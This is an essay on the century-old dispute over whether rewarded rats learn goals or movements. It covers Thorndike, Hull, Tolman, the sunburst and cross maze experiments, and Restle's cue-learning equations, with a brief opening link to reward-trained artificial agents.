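# Goals or movements: what a rewarded agent learns

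## Two accounts of what reward teaches

A hungry rat that finds food in the same part of a maze every day gradually makes fewer wrong turns and eventually runs straight there. Psychologists call the process behind this change reinforcement, the strengthening of behaviour by its consequences, such as food. For more than a century they have disagreed about what the rat has learned. Researchers who train artificial agents by reward now face much the same disagreement.

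Suppose the maze has one junction, and the food lies to the right of it. Everything the rat has done so far could be described as going to the food or as turning right at the junction. As long as the rat starts from the same spot and the food stays put, further runs can't distinguish the two descriptions, because the rat would make the same run under either one. In 1946, the American psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues listed another possibility, that the rat had learned to follow a path with a certain look, such as a pattern of knotholes in the wood. According to the historical review *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021), they set it aside because earlier work suggested that rats have trouble steering by cues inside the maze. Each of the two remaining descriptions had a general theory of learning behind it.

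### Strengthened connections

The theory that reward teaches movements goes back to Edward Thorndike, who studied how cats learn to get out of boxes. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) proposed the law of effect, which says that when an animal makes several responses to a situation, those followed at once or soon afterwards by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it recurs. Responses that bring discomfort become less firmly connected. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Under a companion law, the law of exercise, the connection also grows stronger the more often the animal makes the response in that situation. Thorndike held that these two laws account for all learning.

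Thorndike defined satisfaction by behavior rather than feeling, as a state of affairs that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain and preserve. Satisfaction also has to come quickly. He imagined four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. He thought a cat would learn fastest with the one-second delay and almost certainly never learn with the longest.

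Thorndike also denied the common belief that the idea of an act, or of its result, tends of itself to produce the act. He held that an idea could set off an act only as any other stimulus could, through a connection that experience or instinct had already supplied. For example, when a man in church sees others bare their heads, the sight calls up the thought of taking his hat off, and the thought calls up the movement, each step by habit. Thorndike also held that being in difficulty does not in itself make an animal respond in a way that ends the difficulty. The psychologist Hearst restates the consequence in modern terms, saying that Thorndike's animals form no association between a response and its reward and do not come to expect anything.

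Stimulus-response (S-R) theory holds that reward strengthens a link from a stimulus to a movement, and that the link contains no representation of the reward. John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, partly agreed. Leising and Blaisdell report that he also explained maze running as a chain of stimulus-response links, but rejected the law of effect and thought that frequency and recency, rather than reward, strengthened the links.

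Clark Hull of Yale turned the S-R view into a quantitative theory in his 1943 book *Principles of Behavior*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hull, Clark L*, he held that learning bonds a stimulus to a response, and that it happens only if reinforcement follows the response. Hull tied reinforcement to the reduction of a drive, because his claim would be circular if a reinforcer were simply whatever strengthens behaviour. Eating at the end of the maze reduces hunger, which strengthens the turns that led there, especially those nearest the food. Rats should therefore stop making errors near the food first and errors near the start last.

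Hull called the strength of the link habit strength. By itself it produces no behaviour. A drive such as hunger has to energise it, and the two multiply:

E = H × D

Here H is habit strength, D is drive, and E, which Hull called excitatory potential, determines how readily the response appears. Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, a revision of his principles dated November 1949, gave habit strength a definite curve of growth:

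H = 1 − 10^(−aN)

N is the number of evenly spaced reinforcements and a is a constant. Each reinforcement adds less to H than the one before. For illustration, if a were 0.03, ten reinforcements would bring H to about 0.5, twenty to 0.75 and thirty to 0.87.

At the junction, only right turns have led to food. Suppose H is 0.5 for turning right and 0.2 for turning left. With a drive of 1 the two potentials differ by 0.3, and with a drive of 3 they differ by 0.9. Hull supposed that potentials waver from moment to moment and that the stronger one at that instant determines the turn, so a hungrier rat should make fewer mistakes. With no drive, both potentials are zero and the rat stays where it is. The equation has no term for the food at the end of the arm, even though the rat behaves as if it wants food and knows where to get it. Food affects the rat's choice only because finding it in the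 past raised H.

Hull could even explain a rat that turns right when hungry and left when thirsty. In his theory, drive has a general energising effect, so hunger can energise a response the animal learned when thirsty. But each drive also produces its own internal stimuli, and these can become attached to different turns, just as a light or a tone can.

### Expectations and maps

Tolman, who worked with rats at Berkeley from 1918, found it hard to believe that reward operates in this way. He gave his reasons in an autobiographical essay, reprinted in *Edward Chace Tolman* (Ritchie, 1964). He accepted that motivation matters to learning but objected to Thorndike's mechanism. He complained that in Thorndike's scheme pleasantness is shot at the animal "as from a squirt gun" once the animal has arrived, and has no connection with anything the animal was seeking. He could not see how a past satisfaction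 could act back on the right synapses merely because they were the last to have worked.

This argument against the law of effect is weaker than it sounds. If connections stay open to change for a short while after use, a satisfaction can strengthen them without acting backward in time, and we would expect delay to impair learning, as it did in Thorndike's boxes. Tolman's positive proposal is stronger.

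Tolman thought that a rat learns to expect that responding to a particular sign in a particular way will lead to a particular outcome. Many such expectations together form what he later called a cognitive map, a learned representation of how places are laid out that the animal can use to take routes it has never taken before. He thought these maps could be narrow or broad. A narrow map contains only a single path from the start to the goal, so it is of little use if the start moves. With a broad map, the animal knows enough of the surroundings to choose a suitable new route.

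Hugh Blodgett, a student of Tolman's, let rats run a six-unit maze for six days with no food at the end, feeding them later in their home cages. Their errors hardly fell. On the seventh day they found food in the maze, and over the next few days their errors dropped sharply. Tolman concluded that they had been learning the blind alleys all along and that food gave them a reason to use what they knew. He regarded this "latent learning" as the original crucial evidence for his theory. The result is a problem for Hull's claim that learning happens only with reinforcement, but it doesn't show whether the rats had learned a layout of places or a series of turns.

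In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) tried to define the sentence "This rat expects food at location L" so that expecting food would mean more than having a habit. Under a definition implicit in Tolman's earlier writing, a rat expects food at L if it runs down a path when it is hungry, has been trained on that path and is now back on it. They dropped this definition because an S-R theorist could accept it and replace "expects" with "has a response tendency". In their new definition, the trained path is blocked and other paths lead away from it, one of them straight towards L. The rat expects food at L if it takes that path under these conditions.

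Their model was a hungry person who reads a notice that there is bread in the kitchen and believes it. That belief is not tied to any single movement. The person's movements depend on where he is standing, and if his usual route is blocked, he takes another.

Experiments can test whether any rat meets the definition. Tolman and his colleagues gave 56 rats a few runs across a round table and along a roundabout path to a food box. They then blocked the path and offered twelve long paths fanning out from the table, with six shorter ones beside them. Three rats made no choice. Of the other 53, 19 took the path that ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been, nine took the path at the far right-hand end, and the rest were scattered across the other paths. A lamp that had stood just behind the food box during training was still there in the test, so the rats may simply have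 run towards the light. The experimenters replied that the light now struck the rats at an angle instead of head-on, and that only five rats took either of the two neighbouring paths, where the angle was much the same. That fairly answers the simplest form of the objection. But an experiment with a single lamp gives only limited support to the claim that rats learn a map, and nearly two thirds of the rats that chose did not take the direct path. The experimenters attributed this to too little training, but their experiment could not confirm that explanation.

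### What a theory of behaviour may mention

Neither Hull nor Tolman wanted to return to introspection. Tolman spent much of his 1932 book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, attacking the appeal to private mental contents. He thought that purpose and cognition belong in the description of behaviour itself. Thorndike's cat keeps trying until it is out of the box, and what it does changes with experience. For Tolman, any description of the cat's behaviour had to include these features. For the same reason, he wanted psychologists to define a response by how it changes the animal's relation to its surroundings. He left the muscular details to physiology and called Watson's alternative "muscle-twitchism".

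Tolman later called expectations intervening variables, meaning states that a theorist supposes to lie between observable conditions, such as past training and hours without food, and the behaviour that follows. Hull borrowed the idea, and his habit strength and drive are also intervening variables. Both men put unseen states into their theories, but they differed over which states a theory could start from.

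Hull accepted purpose and knowledge as descriptions of large-scale behaviour, but not as basic units. He held that they had to be derived from stimulus-response links, and he proposed small internal responses to help with the derivation. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937), he had earlier remarked on the long custom of crediting adaptive behaviour to a special agent called "mind". In a 1943 passage quoted in *Place vs. Response Learning*, he suggested guarding against reading human thoughts into animals by treating the organism as "a completely self-maintaining robot".

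The advice supports Hull's side less than he may have hoped. A robot can carry a map, and the 1946 definition of expectation doesn't require the rat to feel or picture anything. A better objection for Hull is that any theory that mentions expectations must explain how they turn into movements, and that Tolman, by his own admission, stated his theory too loosely to yield precise predictions.

### The cross maze

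In the same series of experiments, Tolman's group used a maze that could test the two descriptions of the trained rat against each other. The cross maze, also called a plus maze, has four arms that meet at a centre, and a rat can start from opposite ends. In one layout, the rat starts at the end of the north arm and the food is in the west arm. The rat runs south to the centre, so west is on its right and the rewarded turn is a right turn. When the rat starts from the south arm, it runs north, and a right turn leads east.

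Place learning is learning to go to a particular location in the room, and response learning is learning to make a particular turn. After training from the north, both kinds of learner make the same choice when they start there. When they start from the south, a place learner turns left into the west arm and a response learner turns right into the east arm. A test like this, in which two ways of having learned a task lead to different choices, is called a probe trial. To find the west arm from a new starting point, the rat needs extramaze cues, which are objects and lights outside the maze, such as a window or a radiator, that let it tell one location in the room from another.

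Experimenters can also arrange the training so that only one kind of learning reliably leads to food. In the place task, they start the rat sometimes from the north and sometimes from the south, and leave the food in the west arm. In the response task, they vary the start in the same way but move the food so that a right turn always leads to it. Tolman's group found that rats learned the place task much faster, although later experimenters did not always get the same result.

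### Three questions in one dispute

Tolman's and Hull's theories differed on several matters, and the probe trial directly tests only one of them. A left turn from the south arm supports Tolman on that point and a right turn supports Hull, but neither shows which theory is right overall.

The unit of learning may be a set of movements, meaning a particular pattern of muscle contractions, or an effect that many different movements could achieve. Saying that a rat "turns right" is consistent with both. The rat may have learned a fixed sequence of steps, or it may have learned to get into the right-hand arm of the maze by any means available, including swimming.

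At the junction, the agent may be choosing a location in the room or a turn of the body, and the probe trial is the natural way to test which.

Finally, behaviour may or may not depend on what its outcome is now worth. Suppose the food has become unattractive to the rat since training. If the rat stops running because it knows what the run would bring, its running was goal-directed action, which is behaviour that depends on knowing what the action brings about and on what that outcome is now worth. If it runs as before, its running is a habit, which is behaviour that a stimulus sets off and that is insensitive to what its outcome is now worth. (Hull's habit strength is a different thing, a quantity in his equation.) A change in hunger alone is a poor test, because under Hull's equation a well-fed rat may stop running just because D has fallen. Outcome devaluation is a better test, in which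 the experimenter makes the reward itself unattractive after training and then tests the behaviour without giving the reward.

The two questions could have different answers for the same agent. A rat might reach the west arm from any start, on foot or swimming, and keep doing so long after the food there has lost its appeal. It has learned a place rather than particular movements, but its behaviour is a habit. Another rat might turn right from both arms, and so end up in the wrong arm when it starts from the south, but stop turning right once the food is worthless, because it had learned that a right turn brings food. This rat shows both response learning and goal-directed action. Tolman could describe it as having a narrow map, so even a right turn from the south would not have refuted him.

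Tolman's own 1946 definition of an expectation shows how the questions were conflated. A rat meets the definition by taking the path that points to where the food was. The definition does not cover what the rat would do if it no longer wanted that food. Tolman and his colleagues called the disposition an expectation of food, but they had tested only the direction in which hungry rats set off.

These distinctions require different kinds of evidence. Forcing a trained animal to use new movements helps show whether it learned movements or an effect, and starting it from the south arm of the maze helps show whether it learned a location or a turn. Only changing the outcome's value can test whether the animal's behavior depends on that value. Switching off part of the brain can show that going to a place and making a turn depend on different tissue, but it does not test the role of value unless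 the experimenter also changes the outcome. Computational models provide less direct evidence. If a model that stores only response strengths makes the same choices as the rat, those choices alone do not show that the rat represents the food.

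## Experiments that change the movements needed to reach the goal

If a rat has learned a maze as a sequence of movements, making those movements impossible should destroy the habit, and the rat would have to relearn the maze with whatever movements it has left. If it has learned a route or a destination, it should reach the food by other movements on the first attempt, with few errors.

The first prediction depends on what triggers each movement. S-R theory needs a stimulus for every response, but in a maze of similar wooden alleys it is hard to identify the stimulus for the turn at the fifth corner. Early in the twentieth century, many psychologists thought it was kinaesthesis, the sense of one's own movements from the muscles and joints. On this view, the feel of each turn triggers the next run, and the feel of that run triggers the next turn, until the rat reaches the food. A practised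 pianist seems to play in a similar way, with each movement triggering the next and little need for the printed notes. If a rat that has learned such a chain then has to move differently, its first step produces the wrong feedback, so the chain should break at once.

### The case for muscle feedback

Watson (1907), in *Kinesthetic and Organic Sensations*, concluded by elimination that rats' maze habit needed no sensory basis other than kinaesthesis and other sensations from inside the body. His maze was a small version of the one at Hampton Court, with a correct path forty feet long that rats covered in about twenty seconds after thirty trials. He removed the eyes of some rats and the olfactory bulbs, whiskers or part of the middle ear of others. He also numbed the soles of rats' feet and ran trained rats in the dark. Almost all of these rats learned or ran the maze about as well as intact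 rats.

Removing one sense at a time is a weak test, because a rat that normally steers by sight may switch to touch when it is blinded. A rat that had lost several senses at once is better evidence. *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze* (Curtis, 1936), a dissertation that surveys this early work, describes one of Watson's rats that had no sight, smell or whiskers. The rat learned the maze with difficulty but eventually ran it perfectly.

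Two of Watson's other tests fit his conclusion badly. In 98 trials he put trained rats down at one point partway through the maze, facing either forwards or backwards. In 59 of them the rat found the right direction without first turning a corner. As Curtis points out, straight alleys feel the same to the muscles except in their length, so the rat could not have known where it was from muscle feedback alone. Watson also rotated the whole maze by 180 degrees. This left every turn and distance unchanged, so a rat that had learned a chain of movements should have run the maze as before. But one normal rat, which usually finished in about sixteen seconds, ran into every blind alley and took well over two minutes. The half turn did not affect blind rats, but a later quarter turn confused them too, and Watson declined to offer an explanation.

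Carr and Watson (1908) then looked for direct evidence of kinaesthesis. According to Curtis, they built a maze of long parallel alleys with all the junctions at the two ends. Taking out the middle section and pushing the ends together shortened the alleys but kept the order of turns. This change badly disturbed rats that had mastered the long version. They tended to run too far along each alley and collided with the end walls. A rat that was watching for the wall, or feeling for it with its whiskers, should have stopped in time.

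Psychologists later nicknamed this the "kerplunk" experiment. Leising and Blaisdell describe the apparatus as a single straight alley and say the rats ignored food at the new end. Curtis describes a maze with turns, which agrees better with Carr and Watson's own statement of what they were testing. Leising and Blaisdell also cite a 1964 study by Stoltz and Lott, whose rats repeatedly ran past a large pile of food on a well-trained path. This is some evidence against the view that a trained run is always a flexible search for food, though a rat that expects food only at the end of the path might also run past it.

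The collisions are good evidence that the distance a rat had run controlled when it turned, but weaker evidence that the rat had learned nothing else, because it could know where a turn leads and still use distance to time it. Psychologists at the time often drew the stronger conclusion. Carr (1917), in *Maze Studies with the White Rat. I. Normal Animals*, described running a mastered maze as a "kinaesthetic-motor coordination", with occasional help from touch in an emergency. Walton (1930), in *Visual Cues in Maze Running by the Albino Rat*, called the rat's reliance on kinaesthetic cues a long-accepted doctrine but noted that later researchers were less certain of it.

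### Whether muscle feedback is enough

Some of the doubts came from experiments that kept the movements the same and changed something else. In 1915 Stella Vincent trained rats in a raised maze with hinged side walls, then let the walls down. The distances and turns stayed the same, but the rats had to relearn the maze as if it were new. By Curtis's account, Wayne Dennis found in 1929 that young rats without sight or whiskers could not cross a wide box to an opening in the far corner without touching the sides, even when touching them gave the rats an electric shock. Dennis concluded that kinaesthesis might set the direction of a turn but that sight or touch had to trigger the turn at the right moment.

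Walter Hunter tried to isolate muscle feedback by making rats choose repeatedly at the same place. His rats easily learned to alternate left and right in a box with two exits, but they failed when the correct order was left, left, right, right. *The Temporal Maze and Kinaesthetic Sensory Processes in the White Rat* reports that three rats made no significant progress in about 500 trials each, and five others made none in 200 trials over 50 days. Hunter then built a "temporal maze", in which a rat runs around a loop back to the same junction each time. The rats failed there too, and after 42 trials all of them had developed fixed preferences that made further training useless.

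Hunter's explanation was that feedback from the rat's muscles is an ambiguous stimulus. When the sides simply alternate, the feel of a left turn can always prompt a right turn, but in the double pattern it has to prompt another left turn one time and a right turn the next. Yet rats could learn the double pattern in an ordinary maze, where each choice comes at a new place. Hunter got this result in 1929 even in a maze with alleys of equal length and a path of carefully machined brass strips. The rats must have had some further cue, or some internal trace of the earlier turns.

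John Shepard found one such cue in the floor. His maze consisted of identical units that all required the same turn, except for one that required the opposite turn. Trained rats recognised the exceptional unit even when he started them partway through the maze. They still did so in the dark, after he reshuffled the wall panels, and after he wiped the floor. When he swapped the piece of floor before the exceptional junction with the matching piece one unit earlier, many rats made the exceptional turn one unit too soon. Shepard suspected that they heard differences in how the floor sounded under their feet.

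Curtis tried to remove this cue with a bed of sand covered in oilcloth, and got the clearest demonstration that muscle feedback can control a maze habit. He trained rats on one standard unit followed by the exceptional one. When he started them from other points, they still ran the two-unit pattern, regardless of where the exceptional unit was. But they never learned a three-unit pattern very accurately, even after long training. Muscle feedback can therefore guide a very short sequence when the experimenter has removed nearly all other cues. Rats in ordinary mazes learned much longer sequences and had many more cues to use.

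### Lesions and water

None of these experiments changed how the rat moved. Karl Lashley, an American psychologist who studied where the brain stores habits, changed rats' movements by damaging the nervous system. In *The Survival of the Maze Habit After Cerebellar Injuries* (1926), Lashley and McCarthy chose the cerebellum because it is closely connected to the systems that sense bodily movement and position. They trained seven rats in a maze with eight blind alleys until each had made ten perfect runs in a row, then damaged the cerebellum and compared how well the rats retained the habit before and after the injury.

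Curtis reports that the injury seriously impeded the gait of most of the animals and markedly changed how they moved through the maze. Six of the seven still retained the habit almost perfectly, once the experimenters had allowed for the delay after the operation. The seventh, whose cerebellum they had destroyed completely, lost the habit but relearned it. The experimenters also washed the maze to remove scent and blinded two of the rats, which retained the habit perfectly.

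A rat with an altered gait still gets some feedback from its muscles, so in 1929 Lashley and Josephine Ball tried to disrupt that feedback. They trained rats in the same kind of maze to the same standard, gave them 50 more trials, and then cut various spinal cord pathways in the neck. Most of the rats had marked trouble moving afterwards, but they still remembered the maze more or less perfectly, even in darkness.

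This is strong evidence against a chain that depends on normal muscle feedback, but it has gaps. Between them the operations severed nearly every part of the cord, but no single rat lost every pathway, and nerves entering above the cut could still carry signals from neck movements. The correct turns also alternated between right and left, a pattern that takes very little information to keep up. Lashley thought that the brain held a central record of the general direction and order of the turns, which could guide the run without sensory control, even when the actual movements varied considerably. On this account the rat doesn't rely on a chain of muscle movements, but it also doesn't have to know where the food is, because a stored list of turns would be enough.

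D. A. Macfarlane, working at Berkeley in 1930, changed the movements without injuring the animal. He flooded a maze and had some rats learn to swim through it, while others learned to wade over a floor set below the surface. He then switched the conditions, so swimmers had to wade and waders had to swim. Swimming and wading use the limbs in very different patterns, and the feedback from one should be a poor substitute for the feedback from the other. The switch briefly disturbed the rats, but they then kept to the correct path without having to relearn it.

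Macfarlane's result is hard to reconcile with the usual reading of Carr and Watson's, but the observations themselves are compatible. Suppose a rat tracks roughly how far it has gone, in some form that does not depend on particular muscles. It would run into the wall in Carr and Watson's maze, which had been shortened but still called for familiar movements. It would also find its way through Macfarlane's flooded maze, because the distances were unchanged even though the movements were unfamiliar.

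### A blocked path

Macfarlane's swimmers could follow the route they already knew. In a 1946 experiment, Tolman and colleagues removed most of the route their rats had practised, so the rats had to find a new one. Psychologists call the apparatus the sunburst maze, after the paths that fanned out from the table in the test. The rats had made only five complete runs from the starting point before the test. About a third of those that chose a path took the one that pointed to the food, and only nine per cent took either of the two paths closest to the one they had practised.

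Tolman's group had replied to the objection about the lamp by pointing out that few rats chose the paths next to the correct one. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) describes how Gentry, Brown and Kaplan used the same fact against Tolman in 1947. The paths were only ten degrees apart, so those next to the correct one also led close to the food. Rats that chose by a map should therefore have clustered around the correct path. Choosing the correct path but rarely its neighbours requires either a remarkable ability to tell identical paths apart or some luck.

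Gentry and his colleagues repeated the experiment with the same maze and procedure, except that they made all eighteen paths the same length. No rat took the path to the food. Moving the lamp or using a stronger bulb did not produce shortcuts either. They also added nine runs to test Tolman's suggestion that more training would help, but again no rat took the shortcut.

In 1948 Gentry, Brown and Lee used a different training maze, with eight junctions, to measure how well the rats had learned. By the eleventh day their 80 rats were averaging about a third of an error each. In the test more than half took one of the two paths nearest the blocked one, which led away from the food. In 2018 Wilson and Wilson ran a virtual version of the original maze with human volunteers. The table compares the main results Kim reports with those of the original experiment.

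| Experiment | Took the path towards the food | Took the two paths nearest the trained one |
|---|---|---|
| Tolman and colleagues, 1946 | 36% | 9% |
| Gentry, Brown and Kaplan, 1947 | 0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with nine more training runs | 0% | 30% |
| Gentry, Brown and Lee, 1948 | 5% | 52.5% |
| Wilson and Wilson, 2018 (people, no lamp at the goal) | 5% | 35% |

When Wilson and Wilson put a light at the goal, 20 per cent of their volunteers took the path towards it, more than took any other path. Each condition had only 20 people, so the difference is four people against one. Still, its direction suggests that the lamp mattered in 1946. Birch and Korn (1958) tested rats with some paths kept short, as Tolman had, and again found few approaches to the goal. After 20 more training runs, the lamp influenced the rats more, and when it was moved to the other side, the rats' final choices were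 all on that side.

Young and his colleagues (1967) showed that a rat's choice of roughly the right direction can come from the turns it has practised. They enclosed the maze so that rats could not see out, and at first the rats preferred the side where the food had been, much as Tolman's had. But the training path had more right turns than left, and when the experimenters added a left turn to make the numbers equal, the preference disappeared. This doesn't prove that Tolman's rats were merely inclined to turn right, because the closed maze gave Young's rats little to build a map from.

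Kim concludes that the evidence from the sunburst maze favours response learning over place learning. That seems right for this training procedure, and the 1946 result alone is weak evidence for a cognitive map. But the failed replications do not show that rats learn a chain of muscle movements. A rat that found its alley blocked had to come back out, explore the table and pick a path it had never run. If it chose one near the old alley, it may have been keeping to a familiar direction or approaching a familiar part of the table, and either is more general than repeating its old movements.

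### What survives a change of movement

Macfarlane's and Lashley's results together rule out a fixed chain of muscle movements as a general account of how rats run mazes, but they do not rule out every kind of chain. A swimming rat passes the same walls and corners as a wading rat, in the same order. Each wall or corner could trigger an approach to the next, with whatever limb movements the water requires. An S-R theorist who counts such an approach as a single response can accept everything Macfarlane found. Testing that account requires changing which cues the rat meets on its way, for instance by starting it from the other side of the room.

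These experiments also do not test whether the rat's behaviour depends on its wanting the food. Macfarlane changed how the rat had to reach the food, but not its value to the rat.

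## Experiments that set place against turn in the cross maze

A rat that learned a maze by swimming still meets the same corners in the same order when it wades through. The cross maze removes this regularity because the rat can start from the opposite arm. Experimenters switch the starting arm either throughout training or only in a test afterwards.

### The three tasks

In the place task, the food stays in the west arm whichever end the rat starts from. A movable barrier closes the arm opposite the start, so the rat can only go left or right. If the rat starts from each end equally often, it finds food on half the trials by always turning right and on every trial by always going west.

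In the response task, a right turn always leads to the food, and a rat that keeps going west is correct only half the time. The experimenter trains a separate group of rats on each task and compares how many trials each group needs to reach a fixed standard of accuracy.

Psychologists call the third version the dual-solution task. The rat always starts from the north during training, so going west and turning right both work. On a probe trial from the south, the two solutions lead to opposite arms. This version measures which solution controls the rat's choice when they conflict, rather than how fast rats learn each one.

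All three tasks can give misleading results if a cue inside the maze, such as a scent on the floor, marks the correct arm. In the experiments reported in *The Memory System Engaged During Acquisition*, the researchers therefore rotated the whole maze by a quarter turn after every two trials, so that no part of it stayed in the same area of the room. In a protocol from *Apparatus design and behavioural testing protocol*, the experimenter cleans the arms with ethanol before the probe trial. The objects around the maze and the experimenter stay in place, since the rat could otherwise use the experimenter as a landmark.

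### Opposite results

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish published the first comparison in *Studies in spatial learning. II. Place learning versus response learning* (1946). They trained each rat until it had made ten correct runs in a row. Whyte (2009) reports in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* that only three of the eight rats in the response group reached this criterion within 72 trials, while every rat in the place group did. Williams (1974) reports in *An Application of Geometric Principles to the Place-Versus-Response Issue* that no rat in the place group needed more than eight trials, presumably not counting the ten correct runs. Tolman's group concluded that rats can learn either task, but that orienting towards the goal is simpler and more primitive than learning a turn.

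The difference is large, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that whatever an animal learns faster is more natural to it. The response group was also at a disadvantage, because a rat that goes back to where it last found food makes an error every time the start arm changes. These rats had to stop returning to places as well as learn a turn. Their slow progress may mean that turns are hard to learn, or that places in that room were so conspicuous that the rats kept returning to them.

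Two years later, Blodgett and McCutchan introduced the dual-solution task at the University of Texas and got the opposite result. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, they made the surroundings uniform except for a reflective disc, ten inches across, just outside the maze. For the probe trial, they kept the same start arm and moved the disc to the other side of the room. A rat that had used the disc to find the food should then have entered the opposite arm, but most of the rats made the turn they had practised. Blodgett and McCutchan concluded that, under their conditions, the disposition to make a response was stronger than the disposition to go to a place.

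The use of a single disc may account for much of the disagreement. One object in a uniform room gives a rat little from which to learn a layout. Even a rat that followed the disc might only have learned to run towards or away from something bright, which is an S-R habit. The probe trial also tested the disc against every other cue at once, because only the disc moved while the start arm, the feel of the run and everything else stayed as they had been in training. The rats' choices show that the disc could not outweigh all those cues together, but not what the same rats would have done in an ordinary furnished room.

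Later experimenters changed both features. They surrounded the maze with many objects, left the objects in place, and started the rat from the opposite arm.

### Conditions that tip the result

Experiments in the 1940s and 1950s continued to give mixed results, and the surroundings explained much of the variation. When there was plenty to see outside the maze, as in Galanter and Shaw's 1954 experiment, rats learned the place task faster and went to the old place on probe trials. When there was little to see, as in Scharlock's 1955 experiment, the response task was easier. Chang and Gold showed in 2004 that rats learn the response task more slowly when objects are added around the maze. This supports the idea that Tolman's response group had to overcome a tendency to return to places.

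The amount of training matters too. Ritchie, Aeschliman and Pierce (1950), Hicks (1964), and Packard and McGaugh (1996) found that most rats go to the old place on an early probe trial, but most repeat the turn after long training. In an experiment by Chang and Gold that Whyte describes, six rats had a probe trial after every 20 training trials. Five went to the old place on the first probe, and most repeated the turn on the other four probes. The agreement between laboratories is more persuasive than that first probe, which is weak evidence by itself because six coin tosses give five or more heads about one time in nine.

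Kendler and Gasser found a related pattern in 1948 when they varied the number of rewarded runs in a T-maze that they could convert into a fan of radiating paths. Williams reports that spatial learning increased with the number of rewards up to about eighty and declined beyond that. Few of the rats took the direct path at any stage. Overall, 5.6 per cent did, while about two thirds took the path they had been rewarded on. The only prominent light hung above the choice point, so it did little to help the rats tell one side of the room from the other.

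A rat that has shifted to turning may still know where the food was. Gibson and Shettleworth (2005), in *Place versus response learning revisited*, tested this more directly. They trained rats on a radial maze, which has several arms spreading from a centre, where the rats could use both place and turn. They then rearranged the maze to test each kind of learning separately. Well-trained rats showed strong learning of both. A probe trial in the cross maze puts the two in conflict, so it shows which one prevails and can completely hide the other. Calling an animal a "response learner" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the animal has learned only a response.

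Rats learn the place task quickly when trials are about thirty seconds apart and slowly when they are fifteen to thirty minutes apart, but they learn the response task better at the longer intervals. Thompson and Thompson (1949), in *Reactive inhibition as a factor in maze learning*, studied this difference using Hull's idea that making any response leaves a temporary tendency not to repeat it, which wears off with rest. This tendency would build up when response-task trials are close together, because the correct turn is the same on every trial, whereas in the place task the correct turn changes with the start arm. S-R theorists could thus explain the spacing effect without assuming that rats use a map.

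Stress favours turning. Rats learn the response task faster after being restrained or exposed to the smell of a predator, and they repeat the turn more often on probe trials. *Impaired Spatial Memory and Enhanced Habit Memory in a Rat Model* used a procedure meant to model post-traumatic stress disorder, then trained separate groups of rats on the two tasks more than a week later. The stressed rats did worse on the place task and better on the response task. ("Habit memory" here means learning to make a turn for food, which differs from the sense defined earlier because the training involved no change in what the food was worth.) Drugs that cause anxiety have the same two effects, which suggests that stress may help response learning indirectly, by weakening a competing tendency to go to places.

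The shift from place to turn does not occur in every cross-maze experiment. Rats that must swim through the maze to a hidden platform often show no early preference for place, and in several studies they began by repeating the turn and shifted to place later. The stress of swimming may partly explain this. The shift from place to turn may also be limited to males. Korol and colleagues reported in 2004 that female rats favoured place when their oestrogen was high and turning when it was low, though other laboratories have found no clear preference in females at any stage of the oestrous cycle.

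Tolman had drawn up a similar list in 1948. He thought that a narrow map, good for only one route, probably resulted from brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too many repetitions of the original path, or excessive motivation or frustration. The last three conditions closely match the later findings on surroundings, training and stress. The list partly protects Tolman's theory from results like Blodgett and McCutchan's, and other experimenters could test it because it specifies when a rat should repeat its turn. But an S-R theorist could accept the same list and say that these conditions strengthen a habit or remove its competitors.

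### Restle's cue theory

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle reviewed the controversy and argued that it rested on a badly framed question. He wrote that a rat uses whatever cues are relevant and is neither a place learner nor a response learner by nature. He considered further experiments to decide between the two fruitless. Few psychologists took up the question again.

Restle based his explanation on a distinction between relevant and irrelevant cues. A cue is relevant if the animal can use it to predict where the food will be. Cues outside the maze are relevant only in the place task, while cues inside it, among which Restle counted the feel of the rat's own movements, are relevant only in the response task. Williams reports that Restle also ranked the outside cues, with the rats' home cages first, then windows and other objects in a well-lit room, and then differences in lighting.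 In the experiment by Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, the cages stood nearer one side of the maze than the other, which on Restle's account gave the place group a powerful cue.

The mathematics came from a theory of discrimination learning that Restle had published in 1955. Trabasso (1959), in *A Test of the Hypothesis of Additivity-of-Cues*, a thesis that Restle supervised, sets it out in full. The central equation is

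θ = r / (r + i)

Here r is the number of relevant cues, i is the number of irrelevant cues, and θ is the rate of learning, which equals the proportion of cues that are relevant. On each trial, every relevant cue that the animal has not yet connected with the correct choice has a probability θ of becoming connected with it. Every irrelevant cue that still influences the animal has the same probability θ of losing its influence. The probability of a correct choice is the share of the cues still in play that favour it. For an animal that starts out guessing, these assumptions give the probability of a correct choice on trial n:

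p(n) = 1 − ½(1 − θ)^(n−1) / [θ + (1 − θ)^n]

On the first trial this comes to ½, as it should. Restle assumed that the rate of learning equals the share of cues that are relevant, and did not derive this. Trabasso calls it the "fundamental simplifying assumption" of the theory.

Suppose a room and maze together offer six units of place cues, two units of turn cues and two units that never predict anything. (A unit measures how much influence a set of cues has on behaviour, so one large window may count for several.) In the place task six of the ten units are relevant, and θ is 0.6. In the response task only the two turn units are relevant, so θ is 0.2. When both solutions work, eight units are relevant and θ is 0.8. The equation then gives these chances of a correct choice:

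| Trial | Place task (θ = 0.6) | Response task (θ = 0.2) | Both solutions work (θ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.61 | above 0.99 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.78 | above 0.99 |
| 15 | above 0.99 | 0.91 | above 0.99 |

The same imaginary rat masters the place task within a few trials and is still making mistakes on the response task after fifteen, although nothing in the equation favors places over turns. If the experimenter now hangs plain curtains around the maze and leaves one unit of place cues, the rate is 1/5, or 0.2, for the place task and 2/5, or 0.4, for the response task, so the rat learns the response task faster. The rate for the response task doubles without any added turn cues because the rat has fewer irrelevant cues to learn to ignore. Chang and Gold found the same effect in the other direction, when extra objects made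 the response task harder.

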